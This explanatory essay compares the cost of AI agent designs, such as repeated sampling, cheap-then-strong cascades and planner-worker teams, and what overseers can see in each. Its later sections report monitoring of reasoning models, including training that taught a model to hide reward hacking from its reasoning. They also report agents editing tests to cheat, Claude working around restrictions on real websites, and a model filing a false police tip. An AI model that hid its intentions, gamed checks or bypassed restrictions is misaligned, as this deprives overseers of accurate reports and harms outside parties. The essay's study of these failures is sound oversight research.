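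Part of the 28 points may come from the tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Those two structured scaffolds had identical tools, and Opus's scores with them differed by only about one point. Haiku's score fell 26 points, from 50.7% to 24.5%, when it had to follow a plan made in advance without a rater, so the organisation of the work clearly mattered for the weak model.

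How much the scaffold matters also depends on the task. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) ran GPT-5.4 in three scaffolds. Scores ranged from 56.0% to 57.3% on SWE-bench Lite, but from 45.0% to 55.0% on an early version of Terminal-Bench. Testing on a single benchmark can therefore understate or overstate the scaffold's effect.

#### Repeating an agent that uses tools

When a scaffold repeats a whole agent run, it also repeats all the searching and reading. Simhadri (2026), in *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, measured what this buys with Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older cheap model. HotPotQA asks questions that require combining facts from several articles, FEVER asks whether evidence supports a claim, and GSM8K's word problems need almost no tools. From the reported scores and token counts, one can calculate how many extra tokens each method spent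 for every additional correct answer, compared with a single run:

| Method | HotPotQA | FEVER | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three runs, majority vote | 306,000 | 659,000 | 220,000 |
| Three runs, merged by another call | 583,000 | 256,000 | 85,000 |
| One run, then one call to revise the answer | 360,000 | 166,000 | 10,000 |

A single run used about 9,000 tokens on HotPotQA and under 4,000 on the other two. Several of the gains on the tool-heavy benchmarks were smaller than the variation between repeats of the experiment, so those figures are rough. The GSM8K results varied much less. A single revision raised accuracy on GSM8K from 75.7% to 85.9% and used about 28% more tokens, while merging three runs raised it to 87.7% but used almost four times as many.

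A fourth method, Reflexion, criticises each failed run and tries again with a new plan. It scored highest on both tool-heavy benchmarks. On FEVER, it reached 78.4%, against 62.2% for a single run. But the scaffold used the true answers to decide when to stop retrying. Simhadri says both its accuracy and cost would be different in real use.

### A cheap model against a strong one

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test on long, realistic tasks. The 12 tasks include speeding up code for graphics chips, formalising a mathematical proof and finding a way to attack a browser. Agents had 12 hours and could call a program that scored their work, and only the best score counted.

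The cheap model was Qwen3.8-27B, whose weights anyone can download. Wang and colleagues ran it as up to 100 separate agents and as teams of ten, whose members could read and post notes on a shared forum. They compared the teams with GPT-5.6 Sol agents working alone. One team cost about as much as one or two Sol agents.

For the price of five Sol agents, the Qwen teams achieved a higher best score on four of the eight tasks that allowed the comparison. On the formal proof, one Sol agent beat one Qwen team, but the best of eight Qwen teams scored 52.0 points, compared with 47.9 for the best of five Sol agents at the same total price. Sol's results varied little from run to run, so extra runs added little to its best score, while the best Qwen score kept rising with more runs.

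The price comparison is not entirely even because Wang and colleagues priced Qwen by the time it used on rented chips and Sol by OpenAI's token prices, which may include a larger profit margin. A developer who pays a provider by the token for both models could get a different result.

#### Average and spread

A simple model explains when a cheaper sampler can win. If scores follow a normal distribution with average μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N independent runs is

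expected best = μ + σ × a_N

where a_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one run, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Going from ten runs to a hundred therefore adds only about one standard deviation, for ten times the money.

On one task, classifying the nodes of a graph, a single Qwen agent averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8, while a team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula predicts 82 points for the best of 100 single agents and 92 for the best of ten teams, which also use 100 agents in total. The teams' measured advantage was somewhat larger than predicted. Across all 12 tasks, the formula predicted the winner correctly on nine, and it was least accurate on tasks where scores were far from normally distributed.

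Ten teams of ten agents beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried one. On the graph task, doubling one agent's time from 6 to 12 hours raised its average by 0.7 points, while having two agents work together for 6 hours raised it by 5.4.

#### When the strong model keeps its lead

Other direct comparisons favour the cheap model less. In *SoL-Pi* (2026), one GPT-5.6 Sol agent had two hours to speed up a program that initially took 147,734 processor cycles. The agent reduced this to 1,333 cycles for $39.20. A Sol coordinator with 20 workers running the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna reached 1,366 cycles for $82.12. With a more economical scaffold for the workers, the group achieved the best result, 1,127 cycles, for $60.11, about 50% more than the single agent cost. Each figure comes from one run.

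On ordinary software repair, search has narrowed the gap between cheap and expensive models but hasn't closed it. In *SWE-TRACE* (2026), guided search raised a specially trained 30-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 63.5% to 71.2%. One run of Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.2%. The earlier GPT-5.4 nano experiment showed no clear saving.

### Which tasks favour which design

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differ in how much work a new attempt has to repeat and in whether there is a way to recognise a good result.

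| Feature of the task | Design it favours | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Short, self-contained problem with a reliable free check | Many independent attempts | Dong and Shigida |
| Long exploration before useful work can start | One long run, with restarts only if the budget is large | McFadyen and colleagues |
| Score that a program can measure, where only the best result counts | Several runs or small teams of a cheap model | Wang and colleagues |
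| Open question with no check available | One run of a stronger model in a well-chosen scaffold | Starace |
| Most of the cost is searching and reading | Revising one run before paying for more | Simhadri |

The last row is the least certain, because revision improved results only slightly on the two tool-heavy benchmarks, where its main advantage over the alternatives was lower cost. The third row depends on the scorer, because a flaw in the scorer is more likely to decide the winner when a hundred agents are all working towards the highest score.

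The clock bug fits several rows. An agent has to explore several hundred files, which favours a long run, but the repository has tests, which makes a second or third run worth paying for. The maintainer could give each run enough money to find the fault and test a fix, then start a new run if the agent keeps editing the same file without passing more tests. Trying a cheap model first would make sense only if its whole run, including rereading and failures, costs much less than the strong model's.

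## Combining cheap and strong models in one system

A developer can also use cheap and strong models on the same job, saving the strong models for the parts that need them. In a cascade, a cheap model tries every task first, and the scaffold calls a strong model only if the answer seems unreliable. In a planner-worker system, a strong model divides the job into parts and cheap models complete them. In evolutionary search, cheap and strong models both propose improvements to a pool of solutions, and an automatic evaluator selects which ones to keep.

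### Cheap first, strong on doubt

In a cascade, the scaffold sends each task to the cheap model and then computes a doubt signal. The signal could be a failed test, disagreement between several answers, or an error score from a small trained model. If doubt is below a threshold, the scaffold returns the cheap answer. Otherwise it *escalates*, which means giving the task to the strong model. On average,

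cost per task = c + e × S

where c is the price of a cheap call, S the price of a strong call and e the share of tasks that the scaffold escalates. The cascade costs less than always calling the strong model as long as e is below 1 − c/S. That limit is 90% if the strong model costs ten times as much as the cheap one, and almost 99% at an eightyfold gap.

These limits look easy to meet, but a poor doubt signal can remove the saving. Suppose the cheap model gets 70% of tasks right, and the developer sets the threshold so that the scaffold escalates 90% of the wrong answers. The cost then depends on how many right answers it escalates by mistake:

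| Right answers escalated by mistake | All tasks escalated | Cost relative to strong model only, 10× price gap | Same, 80× price gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 44% | 35% |
| 50% | 62% | 72% | 63% |
| 90% | 90% | 100% | 91% |

The signal in the last row is no better than chance, so the scaffold has to escalate 90% of tasks to catch 90% of errors. A higher threshold would save money but let more wrong answers through.

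*CT0* (2026) checked the formula on a cybersecurity model that can either pick an answer quickly or write one out slowly. Measured in time, most workloads were close to the line the formula predicted, and the quick pass took 6% to 10% as long as writing an answer. In one workload, the selection pass was slow and the system then escalated every case, so the cascade took longer than writing out every answer.

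#### Paying for the signal

The formula leaves out the cost of the doubt signal itself. One common signal comes from sampling the cheap model k times and checking whether the answers agree in meaning. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out that the scaffold pays for all k samples on every task, including those it does not escalate, so the cascade saves money only if

S/c > k / (1 − e)

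A cascade that takes ten samples from the cheap model and escalates 30% of tasks saves money only if the strong model costs over 14 times as much as the cheap one. If the strong model costs 12 times as much, the cascade saves money only if it escalates fewer than one task in six. If it costs 80 times as much, ten samples with 30% escalation would cost 42.5% as much as always using the strong model.

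Model judges can cost more than the answers they check. In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026), a small model wrote clinical notes for 250 patient visits, and the system escalated 62 of them to a large model. This cut the cost of writing the notes from $2.50 to $0.73. But each round of checking took at least twelve calls to a judge, and the system needed more rounds than the large model alone, so it cost 1.74 times as much in total.

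Such costs are easy to overlook. In *Fast Models, Slow Evidence*, Li (2026) tested two fast decision models, which choose from a fixed list of options instead of writing text, on eleven kinds of decision that agents make. The original analysis showed a saving of 23.9%, but Li's own audit found that it had omitted the cost of a pre-screening step. Including that cost reduced the saving to 4.3%. Li had also chosen the thresholds using the same data used to test them, and thresholds meant to miss 5% of cases missed up to 17% on new data.

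Cascades can save money when the first stage is accurate and its signal for when to escalate costs little. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) tested one on CLINC-150, where a model sorts requests into 150 categories. A small model escalated a quarter of its decisions to a commercial one. Together they were right 92.7% of the time, compared with 91.3% for the commercial model alone. The difference is eight decisions out of 600 and could easily be due to chance, but the cascade cost 43% as much as the commercial model alone.

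#### Choosing before or after the cheap answer

A *router* chooses between the cheap and strong models before either has answered, which avoids the cost of a cheap attempt that is then discarded. According to *Is Escalation Worth It?*, a simple router beat the best cascade on four of five datasets, mainly for that reason. But a router has to predict the difficulty from the request alone. Without training for the task, neither of the models Li tested did better than chance at choosing which model to call.

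*TRIAGE* (2026) compared the two approaches using the same judge. Reading the small model's answer gave a much better signal than reading only the question, scoring 0.90 to 0.96 against 0.60 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Whether that was worth the extra call depended on the price gap between the models. Reading the answer first improved quality by 9.7 points at a 25% budget with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now long out of date and differed about seventeenfold in price. With models whose prices differed only two- or threefold, it did worse than random escalation at a 50% budget.

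Today's price gaps therefore favour cascades more strongly for single calls than for long agent runs, where rereading and failed attempts can use up much of the cheap model's price advantage. A time limit on the cheap model's run caps this cost. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) studies a cascade with such a limit, in which models under 40 billion parameters go first.

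Hard requests tend to be long, so the strong model's share of the bill can be larger than its share of requests. In a worked example in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), a router sends 2% of requests to the most expensive model and cuts a monthly bill of $30,000 to $2,772, a factor of 10.8. If those 2% are three times as long as the average request, the factor falls to 7.9.

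An agent can also escalate individual decisions instead of whole tasks. In *SearchJev*, Yan (2026) gave a small model the short decisions in a web search, such as whether a page is relevant and whether the evidence is sufficient. Doubtful cases went to a larger model, which also planned the search, wrote the queries and composed the answer. Searching became 3.7 to 4.7 times as fast, and accuracy rose from 45% to as much as 54%.

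The largest saving comes from a banking benchmark. Nambiar (2026), in *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, adapted the instructions to each model's weaknesses and, in one configuration, sent difficult situations to a larger model, so the saving doesn't come from mixing models alone. By the cost formula, a system at 7% of the frontier model's cost could send at most about 7% of its work to that model. Nambiar notes that the costs exclude developer time and that the method needs a way to tell successful runs from failed ones.

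### A strong planner with cheap workers

In a planner-worker system, a strong model divides the job and writes instructions for each piece. Cheap models carry out the pieces in separate contexts, often in parallel, and a strong model combines the results. Anthropic built Claude's Research feature in a similar way, with a lead agent that plans the work and creates other agents to search at the same time.

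The strong model's calls can still account for most of the cost. Suppose the calendar library needs a larger repair, and Fable 5.2 reads 60,000 tokens and writes a 5,000-token plan that divides the work into ten pieces, for 68 cents. Ten Haiku 5.5 workers do the pieces for 1.1 cents each, or 11 cents in total. Fable then reads ten results of 10,000 tokens each and writes another 5,000 tokens, for $1.00. Fable's two calls make up 94% of the $1.79 total. Using Fable for the workers as well would cost $10.48, but a single Fable attempt at the whole job costs only 88 cents. Dividing the work saves money only if the job is too large for one or two such attempts. Asking the workers for reports of 1,000 tokens each would reduce the total to $1.07.

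Cheap worker models can also make more work for the strong model. The World Economic Forum's *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice* (2026) reports that in tests on 44 supplier invoices, replacing the model that read the documents with a cheaper one raised computation per invoice by about 68%. The increase came from the main agent having to clean up messier text before it could start.

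#### Which tasks divide well

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on six benchmarks, with matched budgets. They used nine models, from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all since replaced. In the main experiment, every member of a team used the same model, so the results show the effect of team structure but not of mixing cheap and strong models. The table shows average success rates. Values marked "about" come from the paper's reported percentage changes.

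| Benchmark | One agent | Separate agents, results joined | Coordinator with workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | about 21% | about 32% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
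| PlanCraft (making objects in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |

In financial analysis, one worker could study regulation and news, another company filings, and a third the effect on operations, before a coordinator combined their findings. This raised success by 28 points, a relative gain of 80.8%. In PlanCraft, by contrast, the steps depend on one another. A single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and made the object. In a team, the coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and these unnecessary assignments used up much of the budget. All four team structures did worse than a single agent on PlanCraft, by 39% to 70% in relative terms.

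Kim and colleagues suggest that teams of agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks, but their own results include exceptions. On Workbench, agents that debated as equals improved on a single agent's 62.9%, and on Terminal-Bench, adding a coordinator lowered the score even though the single agent was below the threshold. The two coding benchmarks used only 20 tasks per configuration, so their scores are typically uncertain by about 20 points either way. Teams also have less room to improve on newer models, since even the small GPT-5.4 nano scores well above the threshold on SWE-bench Verified.

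#### How errors spread in a team

Kim and colleagues also used the agents' logs to estimate how much extra work came from errors in coordination, compared with a single agent:

| Structure | Extra work from errors | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0× | 46.6% |
| Coordinator with workers | 4.4× | 46.3% |
| Coordinator, with workers also talking to each other | 5.1× | 45.2% |
| Agents debating as equals | 7.8× | 47.7% |
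| Separate agents, results joined | 17.2× | 37.0% |

A coordinator limits the spread of errors because it can compare the workers' results before combining them. It was especially good at preventing omissions, where an agent fails to use a fact the team has already established. Letting workers also talk to each other caused more misunderstandings and conflicts over who was doing what.

The separate agents failed 63% of tasks, compared with 53% for a single agent, so the factor of 17.2 does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. Their results are also weak evidence about repeated sampling, because the scaffold joined all the answers together without selecting among them.

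### Cheap and strong proposals under one evaluator

AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2025, uses an evaluator to combine contributions from cheap and strong models. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores any new version. The scaffold then repeats a cycle:

1. It picks some earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
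2. A model proposes a change to one of them.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
4. The scaffold stores promising programs in the database, where later prompts can draw on them.

AlphaEvolve used two models to improve programs. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the cheaper model, suggested many changes quickly, and Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally suggested better ones. Either model could build on a program the other had written. Among other results, the system found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969 needs.

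Novikov and colleagues tested the mixture on two mathematical problems by removing parts of the system. Results were worse when they used only a small model. They did not test the strong model alone at the same cost, so the experiment shows that the strong model helped, but not that the mixture was the best use of the money.

Combining cheap and strong models makes sense if the model that finds more improvements per dollar changes during the search. Suppose a cheap proposal costs 1 cent and improves the program 2% of the time, while a strong one costs 80 cents and improves it 10% of the time. The cheap model finds 2 improvements per dollar and the strong one 0.125. Later, once the easy improvements are gone, the cheap model might succeed once in 10,000 proposals and the strong one once in 100. The strong model then finds slightly more per dollar, 0.0125 against 0.01. A scaffold can therefore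 start with cheap proposals and shift towards strong ones when the score stops rising. The same evaluator still scores both models' proposals, so a flaw in it can mislead the strong model as well.

### Where a strong call earns its price

The evidence for spending the money on planning is weak. In a small test on BrowseComp-Plus, Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models from the same company. For all three companies, teams with a weak coordinator and strong workers did better than the reverse. Mixed teams with a coordinator scored on average 12.6 points below teams of only strong models. In web research the workers read the sources, and a coordinator probably can't use a fact that a worker missed.

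Planning is also hard to separate from the rest of the work. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *The handoff that saved 3%, not 30%*, replayed the logs of 20 agent jobs at the firm Workloft to estimate the savings from switching from Claude Opus 4.8 to a cheaper model once the plan was ready. Letting the cheaper model finish every job would have cut costs by 43% to 62%. But 38% of the later steps looked hard, because the agent opened a new file, reasoned at length or had to change its plan after an error. With a rule that returned such steps to Opus, the saving was only 2.5% to 3.6%. The test did not run a cheaper model, which might have handled many of the steps that the rule classified as hard.

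Integration is a better candidate for the strong model when the pieces of a job affect one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of up to 80 agents built a computer game in a shared code repository. Groups of 80 proposed 876 changes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Groups running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly by keeping each agent to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents had a high merge rate while actually sharing code. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were poor. Each group used one model throughout, so the experiment does not show whether a single strong integrator could have made a group of weak workers succeed.

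A strong model is most worth using for the final judgement, if it is given all the evidence. In another experiment, Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four agents had favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own that together favoured the right one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. For most of the Claude models, the majority chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of 400 runs, which is worse than choosing at random. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of runs, so stronger models reduce the problem but don't remove it.

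*HiddenBench* (2025) found the same failure across 15 models from several developers. Groups of agents answered correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. Groups of people make the same mistake because discussion tends to return to what everyone already knows.

A planner that gives each worker different documents distributes facts in this way. If the workers then vote, or report only their conclusions, a decisive fact that only one of them found may not affect the decision. The scaffold should have workers report the facts they found, with sources, and have one strong model call make the decision. In the calendar example, reading ten short reports and writing a decision would cost 28 cents, less than half the price of the plan.

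## What an overseer can see and stop in each design

A person can also inspect the plans and reports that pass between calls. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023) that this makes an agent built from many calls to weaker models safer than a larger model with the same capabilities.

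He argues that an overseer can more easily tell what the system is doing, and has more places to intervene, because each call does a task that people understand and passes on its result in a form they can read. He adds that the agent has less room to game a measured score because it takes steps that a person would approve of given the goal, instead of steps that raise the score.

The scaffold supplies some of the ability, so each model can also be weaker. This matters to Christiano because of the risk of *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well during training only to serve some other goal. He expects this risk to grow with the complexity of the model that developers optimise *end to end*, meaning that they adjust everything inside it to improve the final result.

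Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a related case in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (2023) for agents whose scaffold stores goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. In their main example, a simulated town called Smallville, each character has a written backstory and a log of memories, which the model uses to write a plan for the next day. Nobody has to translate the goal into a numerical reward, a step that is easy to get wrong. When researchers rewarded an agent for the height of a red block's underside, hoping it would stack the block on a blue one, it learned to flip the red block over.

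Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from Joseph Carlsmith's estimate, which implies about a 10% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI if human-level AI arrives. This is the product of four probabilities, 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95. They argue that agents of this kind lower the first three enough to reduce the total about tenfold. Cutting two of them to a third of their value and another by a tenth would be enough, but these are judgements, not measurements. A readable goal also does not guarantee that the agent follows it. The agents in ImpossibleBench had plain instructions to stop if a test was wrong, and many cheated anyway.

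### Would the readable parts last?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied to Christiano that developers would probably instead train models end to end on long tasks in complicated environments. Planning would then move inside the model, and its written reasoning would become a less faithful record of how it reached its answers. He also knew of almost no tasks where dividing the work among calls did better than a good prompt.

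Christiano answered that useful work already depended on reasoning steps and tool use that models had copied from people, and that end-to-end training would add little. But he expected developers to train the results of this readable work back into the model, because he doubted a system could compete without this step.

Developers have mostly trained agents as Habryka predicted. Current reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning and choose their own steps, often many within a single call. On SWE-bench Lite, changing the scaffold around GPT-5.4 made almost no difference, so the human-designed structure contributed little there. Christiano also thought agents might become as useful as people before reward hacking became serious, but the cheating rates reported earlier contradict that.

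Later results give less support to Habryka's doubts about dividing the work. Adding workers and a coordinator greatly improved results in financial analysis, and MAKER's million-step run depended entirely on dividing the work. Christiano was also right that written reasoning and tools would matter more, and people can still read much of both.

This mixed outcome fits a distinction made in *On the future of language models*. According to the essay, developers can make an agent highly transparent by construction if its ability to pursue goals comes from its scaffold, but not if it comes from *fine-tuning*, which is further training for a task. The essay predicted that developers would combine scaffolding and fine-tuning, as a company both trains its staff and organises their work.

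The number of calls is therefore a poor guide to how easy a system is to oversee. GPT-5.4 nano with eight runs and a selector reached the same score on SWE-bench Verified as one run of Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking, so the two roughly meet Christiano's condition of equal capability. But each nano run is a long loop in which the model picks its own steps, and people designed only the selection stage. Weaker models also don't reliably behave better. In Gray Swan's tests, a cheap Google model cheated most and one of the strongest models cheated least. Those tests don't measure deceptive alignment, so they don't settle that part of Christiano's argument.

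### What each design leaves to read

The table applies the earlier token counts to the clock bug. For the planner, it assumes a larger repair with ten workers.

| Design | What is on record | What may stay inside the model | Where someone can intervene | New text to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strong call | The patch, and the reasoning if the provider returns it | Why it preferred this fix | Before applying the patch | 10,000 tokens |
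| Twenty weak attempts | Twenty patches, their test results and the final choice | Why each patch took its form | Before selection, and before applying the patch | 200,000 tokens, or 10,000 for the chosen attempt |
| Agent loop, 100 steps | Every command and its result | Why it chose each command | Between any two steps | 110,000 tokens |
| Voting on fixed steps | Each prompt, vote and accepted answer | Little, if the steps are small | After any step | Short answers, multiplied by steps and votes |
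| Planner with ten workers | The plan, instructions and reports | What the planner or workers left out | After the plan, and before the results are combined | 15,000 to 105,000 tokens |

A person needs about half an hour to read ten thousand tokens, and most of a working day to read the agent loop's log. A developer can pay a model to read it instead, but that can cost as much as using a cheap model saved. At $8 per million tokens, having Fable 5.2 read the loop's log once costs 88 cents, the same as having Fable attempt the repair itself. Haiku 5.5 could read it for 5.5 cents, but it may miss the same things as the Haiku agent that wrote it.

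The strong call gives an overseer little to read, but only one chance to intervene, after the model has finished its reasoning. An overseer can stop a loop at any step if the scaffold checks before it runs a command. If the scaffold only keeps a log, the overseer finds out about a command only after it has run.

MAKER's run produced over three million responses, too many to read. An overseer would learn more from the strategy in the prompt, the voting rule and a random sample of steps. This works because people wrote the strategy and each call only applied it. Christiano excluded systems in which each call is just a cog in a larger computation. In such a system, a million steps could each be readable and still add up to a plan that no one has read.

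An overseer can read the planner's instructions to the workers and the workers' reports, but the reports may not include everything the workers did. Shorter reports save money and reading time but leave out details that could expose a mistake. The scaffold can keep the workers' full logs for the overseer to check when a report looks doubtful.

#### Discarded attempts

Twenty attempts at one task are also a sample of what the model tends to do. If the model edited the tests in two of them, the maintainer learns that it sometimes does this, even if the chosen patch is clean. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%. But a single call to a strong model provides no such estimate, and making twenty calls to that model would cost far more.

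Many scaffolds don't need failed attempts after picking a winner. But deleting them destroys evidence of cheating and skews the remaining record, because the only cheats left are those that passed the tests. A scaffold should therefore keep every attempt, including those rejected for bad formatting or for being too long. Storing them is cheap, and a program can search them for edited tests or forbidden commands.

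#### The selector

In repeated sampling, no patch has any effect until the selector picks it, so the selector is an efficient place for oversight. A person can read the selector's rule, test it on patches with known faults and require approval before the scaffold applies its choice. A single fault also does the most damage in the selector, because the selector influences every task the system handles.

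The selector's power has a limit, since it can only pick from what the model proposes. If a single attempt contains some unwanted feature with probability q, the chance that even the worst possible selector returns it after n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^n, which is at most n × q

If a feature appears in one in a thousand outputs and the model makes twenty attempts, the limit is 2%. A good selector can also push the rate below one in a thousand. In evolutionary search, the limit applies only to the first round. Later prompts contain programs that the selector chose earlier, so the effect of its choices can build up until the model often proposes something it would almost never have written on its own.

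### How far to trust written reasoning

Every design except a bare call without reasoning produces some text about why the model acted as it did. *On the future of language models* gives a reason to expect this text to be informative. A model does only limited computation for each token, so longer thinking has to pass through the text it writes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument and concludes that reading a model's reasoning is a useful but imperfect safety check, which developers could lose through their choice of training methods.

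In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitoring model caught more reward hacking when it could read another model's reasoning than when it saw only that model's actions. When they penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the monitored model learned to cheat without revealing the intention in its reasoning.

Google later did something similar by accident, in a training run where a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes it as a small run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

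| Over the course of training | Change |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | up 26% |
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the features associated with them, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention hacks less often, although the evidence comes from one small run and one comparison. Google's safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), cites the case to explain why the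 company does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Customers usually can't tell how a developer trained a model's reasoning, and the tests for it are new. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its reasoning, which nobody knew at its release because the benchmark for this did not yet exist. Researchers have also only begun to measure training pressures. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for calculating which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning.

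Overseeing designs with many small calls depends less on honest reasoning. When the scaffold passes only a position, a patch or a list of sourced facts to the next call, an overseer who reads that text sees everything the next call receives from the previous one, even if the reasoning behind it was misleading. The text can still be wrong or leave something out. It could also become harder to read if developers trained whole teams of agents on final results alone, since nothing would then reward the agents for writing notes that people understand.

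### Right answers with faulty steps

A correct result does not show that an agent worked properly. Of the successful deep-research runs described earlier, 36.9% contained at least one harmful error that the agent never corrected. The agent may have accepted a claim without evidence and been lucky. An overseer who checks only results would approve this method, which could fail on the next question.

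Finding the faulty step in a log is hard, even for models. Wang and colleagues selected 1,000 of the runs with clear errors, divided each into about twelve stages, and asked models to mark the faulty ones. Given the whole run, four leading models of the time identified the first error in only 10% to 16% of cases, compared with about 8% for picking a stage at random.

The paper's own method, DRIFT, did better by tracking claims instead of judging stages, raising the best result to 24%. One call lists each claim and where the agent first relied on it, another looks for supporting evidence in the log, and a third traces which later stages used the unsupported claims. On the harder runs, no method exceeded 12%, and larger models were not consistently better. Models were much better at finding some of the errors than at finding where the trouble began, so a warning from such a tool is a reason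 to read the run but may not identify the original error.

It is also hard to tell whether a step changed the outcome. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that search a repository for the files they need to change. The researchers restarted runs from recorded points, let the agent continue eight times from each, and compared how well it did from points before and after particular steps. None of the 190 estimated effects remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

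The steps may still have had an effect. With eight continuations on each side, the standard error of a difference in success can be as large as 25 percentage points, so the experiment could easily miss effects of 20 or 30 points. The agent's task explained 64% of the remaining variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% expected by chance, while the position of the step explained almost none. An overseer with limited time may therefore do better to look for risky tasks than for decisive steps.

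Model judges will pick a decisive step when asked, but their choice depends on how much of the run they are shown. In a study by He and colleagues, a judge assessed the same runs with and without the steps that came after the one being assessed. With those steps included, the judge blamed a later step in 59 of 70 runs, and the average shift was about half the length of the run. Two other judge models showed the same shift. When the judge was shown the whole run, 90% of the steps it chose touched or revealed a correct file, compared with 41% of all steps. It was picking out relevant steps, which had not necessarily changed the result.

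These experiments covered only file searches, and writing a patch may be different. Still, the results favour designs whose steps have answers a program can check. For example, a simple legality check would have caught the illegal move in MAKER's run without replays or a judge. That supports Christiano's preference for small, understandable tasks, at least for jobs people know how to divide this way.

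### When every agent leaves the checking to another

Dividing a job among agents can also make it unclear who should act on a problem. In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues investigated why teams of agents can behave less safely than one agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on.

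Naming a single agent as safety lead helped, and so did having the coordinator publish a safety specification for the whole team. Letting the agents talk in a group chat or criticise each other's work did not reliably help.

In the calendar repair, a worker fixing the display might notice that the conversion code deletes old events. The worker's instructions don't mention conversion, so it could reasonably assume that the worker assigned to that code will find the fault. If the planner tells all workers to report any risk of data loss to one named agent, the worker has a clear place to report the fault, and the overseer knows whose log to read first. Adding reviewers without clear duties could make the problem worse, because each has more reason to assume that another will report it.

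### Attempts that cannot be thrown away

Repeated sampling relies on being able to discard failures. For the clock bug, each attempt works on a fresh copy of the repository, and a bad patch disappears with its copy. But if the agent tests its fix on the live calendar service and sends invitations to real users, twenty attempts could send twenty sets of invitations, and choosing the best patch would not recall the other nineteen.

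The benefit of attempts launched together falls with each one, while the harm does not. If each succeeds with probability p and does lasting damage with probability h, then adding one more to k attempts is worthwhile only if

p × (1 − p)^k × benefit > h × damage

Suppose each attempt has a 15% chance of success (p) and a 1% chance of doing harm (h), and the damage is ten times the benefit. Three attempts are worth making but a fourth is not, even if the calls are free and a perfect verifier picks the winner. Running attempts one at a time and stopping at the first success avoids some of the harm, but each failure makes it more likely that the task is beyond the model.

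Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Overseers can use a log to stop an action only if they read it in time. According to Fortune, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site's operators marked it as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

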